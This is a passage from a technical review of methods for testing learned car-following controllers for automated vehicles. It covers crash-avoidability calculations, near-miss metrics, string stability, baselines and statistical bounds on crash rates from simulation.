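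The leader's top speed of 35.9 m/s is also a problem. The freeway IDM settings that Jiang and colleagues used have a desired speed of 33.3 m/s, so an IDM follower with those settings drops back whenever the leader reaches its top speed, and that part of the run doesn't test car-following.

EPA supplies the traces with one speed value per second, while many simulators advance in steps of a tenth of a second or less. Connecting these values with straight lines makes the leader's acceleration jump once a second. A controller that receives that acceleration will react to the jumps, although they come from the file format and not from driving.

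Drive cycles make it easy for different laboratories to use the same leader. Faghihian, Ansari Bonab and Sargolzaei (2026), in *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles*, simulated a line of CACC vehicles with a hand-written controller behind a US06 leader. They measured string stability as the ratio of the size of each vehicle's speed signal to that of the vehicle ahead, where a value above 1 means the signal grows. The average ratio was 1.0003 with a headway setting of 0.2 s and 0.9999 with 0.5 s. These values are hard to interpret because the cycle's high average speed makes up most of the signal and hides the fluctuations. Jiang and colleagues used a ratio of accelerations, which avoids this problem.

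A whole cycle is still only one context. A tester can make variants by starting at different points or by rescaling the trace. Multiplying every speed by 1.2 raises the accelerations by 20%. Playing the trace 1.2 times faster also raises them by 20% but leaves the speeds unchanged.

### Checking that a crash is avoidable

Suppose leader and follower both travel at 30 m/s. The leader brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops. The follower can brake at 6 m/s² and starts 0.5 s later. The leader stops in 30²/(2 × 8) = 56.25 m. The follower covers 15 m before its brakes act and another 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 m while braking, 90 m in all. It therefore needs a starting gap of 90 − 56.25 = 33.75 m. In general, for two vehicles at the same speed v,

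needed gap = vτ + v²/(2b_F) − v²/(2b_L)

where τ is the follower's delay, and b_F and b_L are the braking rates of follower and leader. The meaning of a result depends on how the starting gap compares with this figure:

| Starting gap | Steady braking needed after 0.5 s | If the follower crashes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 6.3 m/s² | no controller could have stopped in time | something in the set-up is wrong |
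| 45 m | 5.2 m/s² | the controller braked too late or too gently | it braked promptly and hard |
| 120 m | 2.8 m/s² | the controller failed an easy test | weak evidence of emergency braking |

The 45 m gap makes a good test because the follower can avoid a crash but has little time to spare. Even with full braking, it must start within 0.875 s of the leader, which leaves only 0.375 s beyond the assumed delay.

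Impact speed separates good controllers from bad ones even when every controller crashes, as happens from 30 m. A follower that responds perfectly hits the stationary leader at 6.7 m/s, while one that never brakes hits the leader when it is still moving, at a closing speed of about 22 m/s.

The meaning of a crash also depends on who chose the gap. A crash from 30 m shows that the policy follows too closely for such a leader only if the policy settled at that gap by itself before the leader braked. If the tester placed the follower there, the crash is due to the tester's choice. A headway of 1 s at 30 m/s gives this gap, and Jiang and colleagues count 1 s as efficient. A tester should let the policy settle first when examining following distance, and set the gap when examining braking.

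If a follower avoids a collision from a 30 m gap, the tester should check whether the simulator allowed braking above 6 m/s² or left out the delay. A connected vehicle may also avoid the collision without any simulator error, because a message sent as the braking begins can remove part of the delay. With no delay at all, the needed gap falls to 18.75 m. For a CACC controller, it helps to calculate the gap both with and without the message.

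#### How the limits change the answer

The needed gap is very sensitive to the braking that the simulator allows. Kumar and colleagues report that studies commonly limit a learned controller to 3 or 4 m/s², and they found one that allowed 5 m/s². For the leader above, with the same half-second delay, the results are:

| Follower's braking limit | Needed gap | Time headway at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
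| 3 m/s² | 108.75 m | 3.6 s |
| 4 m/s² | 71.25 m | 2.4 s |
| 5 m/s² | 48.75 m | 1.6 s |
| 6 m/s² | 33.75 m | 1.1 s |

A policy that can brake at no more than 3 m/s² will hit this leader from any ordinary following distance, however well it has learned. Reporting the crash as poor generalisation would be a mistake, because it results from a limit that the researchers set.

Small details of the braking can also determine whether a crash is avoidable. If the leader takes half a second to build up to a deceleration of 8 m/s², it travels another 7.4 m before stopping. The needed gap drops to about 26 m, so a crash in the 30 m test becomes avoidable.

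The follower's brakes also take time to respond. Faghihian and colleagues gave an electric Ford Mustang step commands and fitted a simple response curve. From their values, the car takes about 1.1 s to reach 63% of a commanded deceleration. A follower that approaches 6 m/s² of braking that slowly, with no other delay, needs a gap of about 48 m, which makes the 45 m test impossible to pass. Their trials used ordinary commanded deceleration, and a car's emergency brakes may well respond faster. A tester should measure the response of the vehicle being tested before calling a scenario avoidable.

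The formula compares the positions where the two vehicles stop, so it works only if the gap is smallest at the end. If the leader brakes at 4 m/s² and the follower can brake at 6 m/s², the formula gives a negative starting gap. But the gap shrinks by 1.5 m before the follower matches the leader's speed, so the vehicles must start at least that far apart.

The simulator's time step adds a smaller error. Jiang and colleagues update each vehicle's position every 0.1 s using its new speed, so a vehicle braking from 30 m/s stops 1.5 m short of the exact stopping distance. The error cancels if the simulator moves both vehicles in the same way, but it favours the follower if the leader's positions come from a recording.

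The safest way to account for all of these effects is to run the scenario with a simple script before testing the policy. The script brakes as hard as the simulator allows once the delay has passed. If it still crashes, the crash is unavoidable at that delay. Repeating the run with different starting gaps shows the smallest gap at which a crash can be avoided.

### What changes near standstill

Stop-and-go traffic needs different checks because time-based measures work poorly at low speed. Time headway grows rapidly as a vehicle nears standstill, so Kumar and colleagues instead rewarded their controllers for keeping a desired distance, which depends on speed and stays finite when the vehicle stops.

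The headway reward that Jiang and colleagues used has a single peak and falls towards zero as headway grows. A follower therefore receives almost no headway reward whether it has stopped 2 m or 20 m behind a stationary leader. Training then does little to favour one gap over the other, unless the difference affects later rewards.

Their safety reward has a similar gap. It is log(TTC/4) when TTC is 4 s or less and zero otherwise, so the distance at which the penalty starts depends on the closing speed:

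| Closing speed | Gap at which the penalty starts |
|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 40 m |
| 5 m/s | 20 m |
| 2 m/s | 8 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 2 m |

At a closing speed of 0.5 m/s, then, the policy receives no penalty until the gap is under 2 m. This is harmless as long as the leader keeps moving. But suppose the follower is doing 3 m/s and the leader, doing 2.5 m/s, brakes at 3 m/s² and stops within 1 m. A follower that also brakes at up to 3 m/s², with the 1.1 s response measured on the Mustang, travels 3.6 m and needs a gap of about 2.5 m. A policy that had let the gap shrink to just over 2 m would hit the leader, having received no penalty before the leader braked. It can learn to keep more distance only if leaders in training stop abruptly at such speeds often enough.

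In Jiang and colleagues' system, the IDM underneath the learned correction would hide much of this weakness. At 3 m/s, its desired gap is 6.5 m. To find out what the learned part contributes in a queue, a tester should run the IDM alone behind the same leader.

In a creeping queue, a failsafe that overrides the controller could be controlling the vehicle most of the time. The Nashville failsafe, which uses a cautious version of TTC, would brake at any gap up to 11.4 m with the follower at 3 m/s and the leader at 2.5 m/s.

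Delay also matters more at low speed. When a vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s, a half-second delay accounts for 15 m of the 90 m it needs to stop, or 17%. From 3 m/s, the delay accounts for 1.5 m of 2.25 m, or 67%. A simulator with instant brakes therefore leaves out most of the stopping distance in stop-and-go traffic, where gaps are shortest.

Simulators also have to keep speed from falling below zero. If a follower at 0.3 m/s brakes at 6 m/s² for a tenth of a second, its calculated speed is −0.3 m/s, which the simulator resets to zero. The vehicle has then slowed at only 3 m/s², although the log may show the commanded 6 m/s². Once the vehicle has stopped, every braking command has the same effect, so a policy that brakes steadily looks identical to one whose braking commands fluctuate. That difference could matter on a physical car. The update rules that Jiang and colleagues and Kumar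 and colleagues print have no lower limit on speed, so their code must add one elsewhere. Without it, a braking follower would roll backwards and widen the gap, which could hide a collision.

A usable queue profile needs complete stops, restarts and slow driving in between. The leader could, for example, accelerate at 1 m/s² to a speed between 1 and 5 m/s, hold it for 2 to 10 s, brake to a standstill at 1 to 3 m/s², wait for 2 to 30 s and repeat this ten times. The tester draws each value at random from these ranges and logs it. The tester also has to set a limit beforehand on how far the follower may fall behind, because a follower could otherwise avoid collisions by never starting to move.

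### What a replayed leader cannot show

In both scenarios, the leader normally keeps to its speed profile whatever happens behind it. Kumar and colleagues, for example, read the leader's speed directly from the data at every step. This is a reasonable simplification in a single lane, because drivers respond mainly to the traffic ahead. It also makes comparison fair, because every controller gets the same leader.

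The most serious omission is other drivers moving into the gap. Suppose a policy keeps 60 m behind a replayed leader at 30 m/s. It easily passes the braking test above, which requires only 33.75 m. On a busy motorway, however, a driver in the next lane may pull into that space. If a 5 m car enters the middle of the gap at the same speed, the follower has 27.5 m left, which is too little if the new leader then brakes at 8 m/s². A policy can therefore pass in a single-lane simulation by keeping a distance that other drivers would not leave open on a real road.

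Replay can also make a test too harsh, because a recorded leader doesn't react to the car behind it. A real driver who notices a car closing fast from behind may ease off the brake or change lanes.

A replayed vehicle can send messages to connected vehicles but cannot respond to theirs. The lead vehicle in the tests by Jiang and colleagues is replayed from a recording, so those tests cannot show how a leader might brake more gently to help its followers.

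On a ring road, replay would remove the effect under study. The CAV's smoothing travels back around the ring until it reaches the vehicle in front of the CAV, but a leader that follows a fixed trace would not respond to it.

The alternative is to give the leader its own driving rule, but the result is then only as good as that rule. Poudel and colleagues tried to improve on the IDM with a hybrid. At short gaps, a small neural network imitated the I-24 drivers, and at longer gaps the program drew accelerations at random to reproduce realistic variety. The hybrid produces more varied traffic, but their filter had removed almost all data below 3 m/s, so the network had no real examples of creeping to imitate, and its behaviour in a queue would itself be an extrapolation.

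Reactive traffic also makes controllers harder to compare, because each one changes how the vehicles around it behave, so each faces a slightly different test. It makes sense to compare controllers behind a replayed leader first, then add a second lane of reactive drivers to see whether the controllers still keep a safe gap.

### Searching for failures automatically

Hand-picked scenarios contain only the dangers that somebody thought of. A tester can search more widely by running a grid of scenarios. Varying the leader's braking from 2 to 8 m/s² in steps of 1, and the starting headway from 1 to 3 s in steps of 0.25, takes 63 runs. After the tester removes the cases where a crash was unavoidable, the remaining results show where the policy fails. If the policy avoids a crash under the hardest braking at 1.5 s but crashes at 2 s when the leader brakes more gently, it has a defect that a single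 scenario would probably have missed.

A grid becomes impractical when the leader can do something different every second. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015 for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, uses an algorithm to choose the disturbances. Koren and colleagues applied it in 2018 to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. For car-following it would work like this:

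1. The tester freezes the policy and states how likely each leader acceleration is.
2. At every step, the search algorithm picks an acceleration for the leader.
3. It scores well if the follower crashes, somewhat less well for a near miss, and loses points for unlikely accelerations.
4. Over many runs it learns to produce the most likely crash it can find.

In a hypothetical example, the tester treats the leader's acceleration in each second as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 m/s². An acceleration of a then lowers the logarithm of the probability by a²/2 compared with no acceleration. Four seconds of braking at 8 m/s² lower it by 128, while twenty seconds of alternating between 2 m/s² of acceleration and 2 m/s² of braking lower it by only 40. If both make the follower crash, the algorithm ranks the alternating leader higher, a scenario that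 a person writing them by hand might never have tried.

That preference depends on the assumed probabilities. A driver who is braking now will probably still be braking a second later, so treating the seconds as independent makes sustained braking look much rarer than it is. With a poor probability model, a search may concentrate on lead-vehicle behavior that never occurs and miss behavior that is common.

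The algorithm will also find unavoidable crashes unless the tester rules them out. The tester can again use the full-braking script, counting a crash against the policy only if the script avoids a crash when it starts from the same position behind the same leader.

Later methods changed both the search and its purpose. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Feng and colleagues trained surrounding vehicles to behave dangerously at critical moments, then weighted the results to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic. More recent work has trained generative models to produce many different failures, whereas earlier searches tended to return variations of one failure.

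A hand-picked scenario supports a claim about one specific situation, such as "the policy stopped in time from 45 m behind a leader braking at 8 m/s²", and other teams can repeat the test. A crash found by search proves that the policy can fail behind a particular leader. However, the proportion of search runs that end in a crash doesn't measure how often the policy would crash in traffic, because the algorithm was looking for crashes.

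A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because the policy may be robust or the search may have been too short, used the wrong probabilities or got stuck. The tester can check the search by running it on a deliberately weakened policy, such as one with an extra second of delay. If the search misses that failure too, its result for the original policy is very weak evidence of robustness.

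## Scoring the runs and working out what they rule out

After a test, the tester has to reduce a log of positions, speeds and accelerations to a few numbers. The first is the number of collisions, but a reasonable controller often has none, and a count of zero doesn't distinguish a run with safe margins from one that avoided a crash by luck. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of ways to measure how dangerous a traffic situation is, warns that a safety argument based only on accidents uses a very small sample. Counting near misses enlarges the sample, but every near-miss measure fails to detect some kind of danger.

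### Near misses and required braking

The lowest TTC in a run is a common measure of near misses. According to *Enhancing Traffic Safety Analysis with Digital Twin Technology* (2025), researchers often count a TTC below 3 s as a traffic conflict, meaning a near miss with a significant risk of collision. TTC doesn't measure how severe the collision would be. A follower 2 m behind its leader and closing at 1 m/s has a TTC of 2 s, and so does one 30 m behind and closing at 15 m/s. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists later indices that add severity for this reason.

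The required deceleration separates these two cases. It is the steady braking that would bring the closing speed to zero just as the gap runs out, provided the leader keeps its present speed:

required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

The 2 appears because the closing speed falls steadily to zero, so its average is half its starting value. The follower 2 m away must brake at 0.25 m/s², and the one 30 m away at 3.75 m/s². Researchers usually call this measure DRAC, for deceleration rate to avoid a crash.

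Readers should check each paper's DRAC formula before comparing values. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) describes DRAC as the lowest deceleration that prevents a collision, but its printed formula omits the 2 in the denominator, which doubles every value. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of real cars driving under ACC, makes the same omission and counts the moments when DRAC exceeds thresholds between 2 and 5 m/s². If its calculations follow the printed formula, those thresholds correspond to required braking of only 1 to 2.5 m/s².

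TTC and DRAC share a more serious weakness. Both assume that nobody changes speed, as *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflicts at signalised intersections, makes explicit. In the 45 m braking test from the previous section, both vehicles start at 30 m/s and the leader brakes at 8 m/s². Half a second later the leader is down to 26 m/s and the gap is 44 m. TTC is 11 s and DRAC is under 0.2 m/s², so neither indicates danger. Yet the follower has to brake at 5.2 m/s² from that moment to avoid a crash. When the leader is braking to a standstill, a better formula adds its stopping distance to the room available:

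required deceleration = v_F² / (2 × (gap + v_L²/(2b_L)))

Here v_F and v_L are the follower's and leader's speeds, and b_L is the leader's braking rate. In this example the formula gives the correct 5.2 m/s².

Filters and averages can hide the most dangerous moments of a run. *HERMES* excludes DRAC values above 10 m/s², which may be sensible for noisy recordings of real traffic. In a simulator, DRAC grows without limit just before an impact, so the same filter would delete the collision. The study of ACC cars reports the share of time points beyond each threshold. Two dangerous seconds make up 3.3% of a one-minute run but only 0.3% of a ten-minute run, although the danger is the same. A better summary would give the number of runs that crossed the threshold and the worst value in each run.

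The choice of threshold also needs justification. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* points out that a suitable TTC limit can differ between human and automated drivers. The review also distinguishes a threshold's sensitivity, the share of critical situations it flags, from its specificity, the share of harmless ones it does not flag. The tester can estimate both in a simulator by rerunning each case with an extra half-second of brake delay, treating the cases that now end in a collision as critical, and comparing them with the cases the threshold had flagged.

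### Comfort, throughput and energy

Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is the usual measure of comfort. A vehicle that goes from no braking to 6 m/s² in half a second has a jerk of 12 m/s³. If a simulator allows the same change in one 0.1-second step, the jerk is 60 m/s³, so jerk values from simulators with different time steps are not comparable. High jerk can also be the right response, because a controller that brakes gently behind a hard-braking leader may crash despite scoring well on comfort. Comfort is therefore best scored in ordinary following, with the emergency phase reported separately.

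A controller may be safe and comfortable only because it follows at a long distance, which reduces the number of vehicles a lane can carry. At a steady speed v, a lane of vehicles of length L with time headway h carries 3600/(h + L/v) vehicles per hour. For 5 m cars at 30 m/s, raising the headway from 1.5 s to 2.5 s cuts the flow from 2,160 to 1,350 vehicles per hour. In a test with a destination, the equivalent problem is a vehicle that never arrives. *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports safety and success separately because a vehicle still waiting at an intersection when time runs out is safe but has not succeeded.

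*IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated intersections for testing controllers that cut emissions, uses a stricter rule. It sets a policy's emission benefit to zero at any intersection where the policy reduces the number of vehicles getting through, so no policy can earn credit by holding traffic back. This makes a zero harder to interpret, because it could mean that the policy changed nothing or that it let fewer vehicles through.

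Energy comparisons need the same leader, distance and final speed. Faghihian and colleagues measured the power drawn by a real electric car at the back of a partly simulated line. The car used 421 kJ with their controller and 685 kJ with a baseline controller. The difference of 264 kJ is close to the kinetic energy of a 2,000 kg car moving at 16 m/s, which is about 256 kJ. A controller whose run ends with the car at rest can therefore appear far more wasteful or far more economical than one whose run ends at speed, depending on how much energy the brakes recover.

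When researchers estimate energy use instead of measuring it, the estimate can only reflect what the model includes. The study of ACC cars used VT-Micro, a formula that predicts fuel use from only speed and acceleration, so the formula cannot account for the lower air drag when one car closely follows another.

### String stability

All the measures so far can look good for one follower while the traffic behind it gets steadily worse. To detect this, the tester compares the size of a disturbance in neighbouring vehicles:

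gain = size of the speed disturbance in a vehicle / size in the vehicle ahead

The disturbance is the departure from the steady speed, and its size can be the peak or the root mean square, as long as it is the same for both vehicles. A line is string stable if the gain never exceeds 1. Because each vehicle passes its disturbance on to the next, the gains multiply. Suppose the leader's speed swings by 2 m/s either side of its average:

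| Gain per vehicle | Swing of 1st follower | 5th | 10th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.7 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 1.02 | 2.0 m/s | 2.2 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 3.0 m/s |
| 1.1 | 2.2 m/s | 3.2 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 13.5 m/s |

One safe follower proves little about a line of them, because the swing in speed can grow from each vehicle to the next. With a gain of 1.1, the first follower's swing is only 0.2 m/s larger than the leader's 2 m/s, and that follower could pass every test described above. By the tenth follower the swing is 2 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 5.2 m/s. If the line averages 5 m/s, that vehicle stops.

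The gain also depends on traffic speed and the period of the disturbance. A calculation for small disturbances shows that the IDM with the roundabout settings from the first section damps oscillations of every period at around 20 m/s. At around 10 m/s, it still shrinks a 10 s oscillation by about a fifth per vehicle, but a 40 s oscillation grows by about 1.5% per vehicle, which more than quadruples it over 100 vehicles. A tester who used only motorway speeds or short oscillations would conclude that the line was stable.

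Engineers often summarise this behaviour by the largest gain over all frequencies, called the H-infinity norm. Bahavarnia and Taha (2026), in *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles*, note that a norm of at most 1 is sufficient but not necessary for stability on a ring road. Their analysis, like most in this field, replaces each car-following rule with a linear approximation that holds only for small disturbances, and a leader braking at 8 m/s² creates a large one. The tester should therefore also simulate ten or more copies of the controller in a line behind such a leader and record each vehicle's smallest gap.

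In mixed traffic, the gains of successive vehicles multiply, so nine human drivers with a gain of 1.1 each at a given frequency enlarge a disturbance by a factor of 2.36. A single CAV among them would need a gain of about 0.42 at that frequency just to cancel the growth.

### Comparison controllers

A crash rate of 8% behind an unseen leader is hard to interpret on its own, just as Long and colleagues' headway errors were before the comparison with a linear controller. *Context-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2025) excluded overtaking from its measure of generalisation because a faster opponent is harder to overtake however well the policy has learned.

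One comparison should be with a simple, well-tuned rule, such as the IDM or a linear CACC controller. A typical linear CACC rule is

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (leader's speed − own speed) + k₃ × leader's acceleration

where the leader's acceleration arrives by radio. The tester chooses the three constants by trying many combinations on the development scenarios, then freezes them as for the learned policy. Both controllers need the same braking limits, delays, messages and failsafe. Otherwise the test compares equipment and not control rules.

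Jayawardana and colleagues fitted the IDM in *IntersectionZoo* to recordings of real drivers, so it is a good baseline for testing whether a policy improves on human driving. Beating it does not show that learning was necessary, because an IDM tuned for low emissions or safe braking might do just as well.

A weak baseline can also make a new controller look better than it is. Behind the US06 leader, Faghihian and colleagues obtained an average speed ratio of 1.36 for their baseline, a conventional feedback controller, compared with 0.9999 for their own design. In a different scenario, the baseline's ratio was 0.998. Part of the difference on US06 may therefore come from how the baseline was tuned, and retuning it for that cycle would show how much.

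The other useful comparison is with a specialist, a policy trained on the test scenario itself. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that policies which generalise are often suboptimal in individual environments. Comparing them with a specialist measures that loss. Zhang and colleagues trained policies in several kinds of simulated traffic and tested each policy in four kinds. The policy trained in each kind of traffic got the best results there, so the researchers treated those results as upper bounds and left them out of the ranking.

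These invented crash rates show how the comparisons change the reading of the same 8%:

| Zero-shot policy | Tuned IDM | Specialist | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 20% | 7% | hard scenario, and the policy transfers well |
| 8% | 9% | 1% | learning can solve it, but the training did not cover it |
| 8% | 1% | 1% | the policy fails where a simple rule succeeds |

The specialist's training may have gone badly, so its performance is not a strict upper bound. The full-braking script from the previous section is a more reliable check on whether a crash was avoidable.

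### Averages, worst runs and selected tasks

If the smallest gap is 20 m in 99 runs and the hundredth run ends in a collision, the average smallest gap is still 19.8 m, which looks very safe. Some averages that statisticians recommend for comparing learning methods are even less suitable for safety. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026), for example, reports interquartile means, which discard the highest and lowest quarters of the values so that a few odd results have less effect on comparisons between methods. If a tester took the interquartile mean of individual driving runs, up to a quarter of them could end in a crash without affecting the score.

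A safety report should therefore give the number of collisions, the worst value of each measure and the spread of results for each context. Percentiles help, but the worst 1% of 300 runs is only three runs. In *IntersectionZoo*, Jayawardana and colleagues plotted a histogram for each learning method, showing how many intersection approaches had each level of benefit. Many showed no improvement over human-like driving, or did worse, which a citywide average could have hidden.

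The choice of scenarios can mislead in the same way. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022) examined this problem in traffic signal control in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers commonly judged a method on a few chosen intersections, although the task covers intersections of many shapes and traffic volumes. The team evaluated six methods from an existing benchmark, four of them learned, on 164 intersections from Salt Lake City. They scored each method by average delay per vehicle, scaled so that an untuned fixed-time signal scores 1 and lower is better.

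On the single intersection behind the earlier results, a learned method called IPPO scored 0.84, well ahead of the untuned signal. Over the whole set it scored 1.7 and came last. A tuned fixed-time signal and max pressure, a non-learned rule that responds to queues, both beat all four learned methods. The ranking depended largely on which intersection the researchers used.

The study trained a separate model for each intersection, so it tested training methods rather than a frozen policy's ability to handle new traffic. The team also cautioned that their results are not evidence against using reinforcement learning for traffic signals. The same selection problem can still arise in zero-shot tests, where a researcher can just as easily pick two leader profiles that happen to suit the policy.

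Testing every task can take a lot of compute when each needs its own training run, so the team estimated the overall score from a sample of intersections. Grouping similar intersections and testing one from each group gave better estimates than random sampling, and the estimates were reasonably accurate with half as many models as intersections. Zero-shot testing is easier because running a frozen policy takes far less compute than training a new one.

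*IntersectionZoo* later enlarged the set to 16,334 intersections in ten US cities and about a million traffic scenarios. It also tested whether policies trained in one city worked in another. The four learning methods performed poorly even in the city where they were trained, so the problem extends beyond the small set of signal controllers in the 2022 study.

### What a run of zero crashes rules out

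Suppose a policy drives 300 independent runs of a scenario without a collision. If its true probability of crashing in a run is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, that chance is about 5%. Any higher p makes a collision-free result less likely, so 1% is called the 95% upper bound on the crash probability. When there are no collisions, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

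The bound is the highest crash rate the policy could have without making the result surprising. It is not an estimate of the actual rate, which could be zero. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 crash-free runs. A single crash in the 300 runs would raise it to about 1.6%.

The calculation requires the runs to be independent draws from the scenarios that the claim covers. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten leader profiles with 30 random seeds each, where the seeds change only minor details such as sensor noise. If the profile alone determines whether the policy crashes, all 30 runs with the same profile have the same result, and the test contains only ten independent observations. The upper bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

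Most tests fall somewhere between these extremes. A rough guide from survey statistics is to divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per profile and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical:

| ρ | Effective number of runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

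A test with no crashes gives no direct way to estimate ρ for crashes, but the smallest gaps give some indication of it. If they differ greatly between profiles and hardly at all between seeds, the bound is probably close to 26%. Running 300 different profiles with one seed each avoids this problem and takes the same computing time. The profiles must also be a random sample from a stated range. If the tester picked ten by hand, even the 26% bound does not apply to other profiles.

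Published tests often have this structure. Zhang and colleagues prepared 200 cases for each of their four road layouts and ran each case with ten seeds, making 2,000 episodes per layout. They pooled results from four kinds of traffic and used 8,000 samples in their significance tests. If the starting positions and routes strongly affect the outcome, the effective sample size is much closer to 200. For a success rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points with 2,000 independent runs and 5.5 points with 200. Their largest differences would probably remain significant after this correction, but small ones might not. Data from physical cars can have the same problem. The study of ACC cars uses 326 pairs of vehicles as its units of analysis, but the pairs come from 59 lines of cars, in which neighbouring pairs share a vehicle and react to the same events.

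#### Training seeds and test seeds

Test seeds change the traffic that a trained policy encounters, while training seeds change the policy itself by changing its starting parameters and what it experiences while learning. Running more test seeds gives a better estimate of one policy's crash rate but doesn't show how the policy would perform if it were trained again.

Suppose a team trains ten policies with different seeds. Nine never crash, and one crashes in 20% of test runs. The average crash rate is 2%, but no policy has that rate. Someone about to deploy one of the nine needs that policy's own record on fresh scenarios, while the fact that one training run in ten produced a dangerous policy matters more to someone who plans to retrain the controller every month. Even if all ten had been safe, the upper bound on the share of dangerous policies would still be 26%.

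*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* separates these levels. The researchers trained with ten seeds and tested each resulting policy ten times in each of 20 contexts per set. This gives 2,000 test runs per set but only ten training runs, so a claim about the training method rests on ten observations. Zhang and colleagues report 192,000 test episodes, but these come from six policies, one for each training approach. Their significance tests therefore support claims about those six policies more directly than claims about the training approaches.

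### From a rate per scenario to a rate per kilometre

A bound of 1% applies each time the scenario occurs. To convert it into a rate per kilometre, the tester needs to know how often that is. If a vehicle meets such an event once every 10,000 km, then

0.01 crashes per event × 1 event per 10,000 km = 1 crash per 1,000,000 km

This is an upper bound on one scenario's contribution to the total. If the event occurs once every 1,000 km, the bound rises to one crash per 100,000 km, even though the test and its results are the same.

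The frequency has to come from other data, such as recordings of ordinary driving, because the tester decided how often the leader would brake in the test. In their 2022 study, Jayawardana and colleagues calculate a method's overall performance by multiplying each task's score by that task's importance and adding the results. They explicitly assume that the importance is known. For their intersections, they based it on how often each kind occurs in Salt Lake City.

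For car-following, the event has to be defined the same way in the fleet's records as in the test. The records might count any braking above 3 m/s² as "hard braking", while the test used 8 m/s². How often the event occurs may also depend on the controller. A controller that keeps short gaps will more often be close behind when a leader brakes, so data from human drivers may not apply to it.

The tester calculates the total crash rate by multiplying each scenario's frequency by its crash probability and adding the results. If there are 50 scenarios and each is bounded at one crash per million kilometres, the bounds add up to one crash per 20,000 km. The true total may be far lower, since the policy's crash rate is unlikely to be at its bound in every scenario. But the sum leaves out any scenario that nobody thought to test.

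#### Why driving alone takes too long

The alternative is to count crashes on public roads, where every scenario occurs at its natural frequency. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation argued that this would take an impractical amount of driving, because serious crashes are rare per kilometre.

If we take a round figure of one fatal crash per 100 million km for human drivers, then by the same bound as before, a fleet must drive about 300 million km without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that an automated vehicle is no worse. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at an average of 40 km/h cover about 35 million km a year, so they would need more than eight years.

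Measuring the rate takes even longer than bounding it. The relative margin of error on a count of N crashes is roughly 1.96/√N, so estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 fatal crashes, or 9.6 billion km at the assumed rate. After any significant change to the controller, the earlier kilometres may no longer count.

Simulation removes the time limit, but the results still depend on how realistic the simulator is. If a scenario occurs once per 10,000 km, bounding its contribution at one crash per 100 million km takes 30,000 independent, crash-free runs, which a simple simulator can complete quickly. That bound applies to the simulated vehicle and leaders. More runs narrow the statistical uncertainty but don't make the simulated brakes or traffic more realistic.

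#### Accelerated testing

Even in simulation, most ordinary driving is uneventful. Accelerated testing makes dangerous events more common than they are on the road and then corrects for this, a technique known as importance sampling. Each run receives a weight:

weight = probability of the run in real traffic / probability of the run in the test

Each run that crashed scores its weight, and every other run scores zero. The average score over all runs estimates the crash probability in real traffic. Feng and colleagues used this approach in the 2023 *Nature* paper described earlier and reported speeding up evaluation by several orders of magnitude.

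In an invented example, one braking event in 1,000 is hard and the rest are mild. The tester runs 500 hard and 500 mild events. Each hard run has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each mild run 0.999/0.5, or about 2. Ten of the hard runs end in a crash and none of the mild ones do. The estimated crash probability is 10 × 0.002/1,000, or 2 in 100,000 braking events. If the tester had sampled hard and mild events at their natural rates, it would have taken about half a million runs to see ten crashes.

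The estimate depends heavily on the mild runs being safe. With no crashes in 500 mild runs, the upper bound on their crash rate is about 0.6%. Nearly all real braking is mild, so the bound on the overall rate is also about 0.6%, which is 300 times the estimate. One crash in the mild runs would have added 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, a hundred times as much as all ten hard crashes together.

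Accelerated testing therefore saves effort only when the tester has good reason to believe the neglected cases are harmless. For a simple hand-written rule, the tester may be able to show that milder braking is always safer. A learned policy can have isolated failures in gentle traffic, so the tester has to sample the mild cases heavily too. Calculating the weights also requires the real probability of each event, and an error in that probability causes an error in the result. If hard braking is really ten times as common as assumed, those ten crashes should count ten times as much.

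## What tests with unseen leader behaviour found

Two simulation studies appear to disagree about what a car-following controller must train on before it can handle an unfamiliar leader. Zhou, Peeta and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of stop-and-go traffic on training learning-based car-following control*, argue that a reinforcement learning controller trained only behind constant-speed leaders can generalise. Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2024), in *Towards robust car-following based on deep reinforcement learning*, found that controllers trained behind recorded human drivers, whose speed varies far more, can crash when the leader brakes fully. They trained their own controller behind synthetic leaders that speed up and slow down at random.

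### Why constant-speed leaders might be enough

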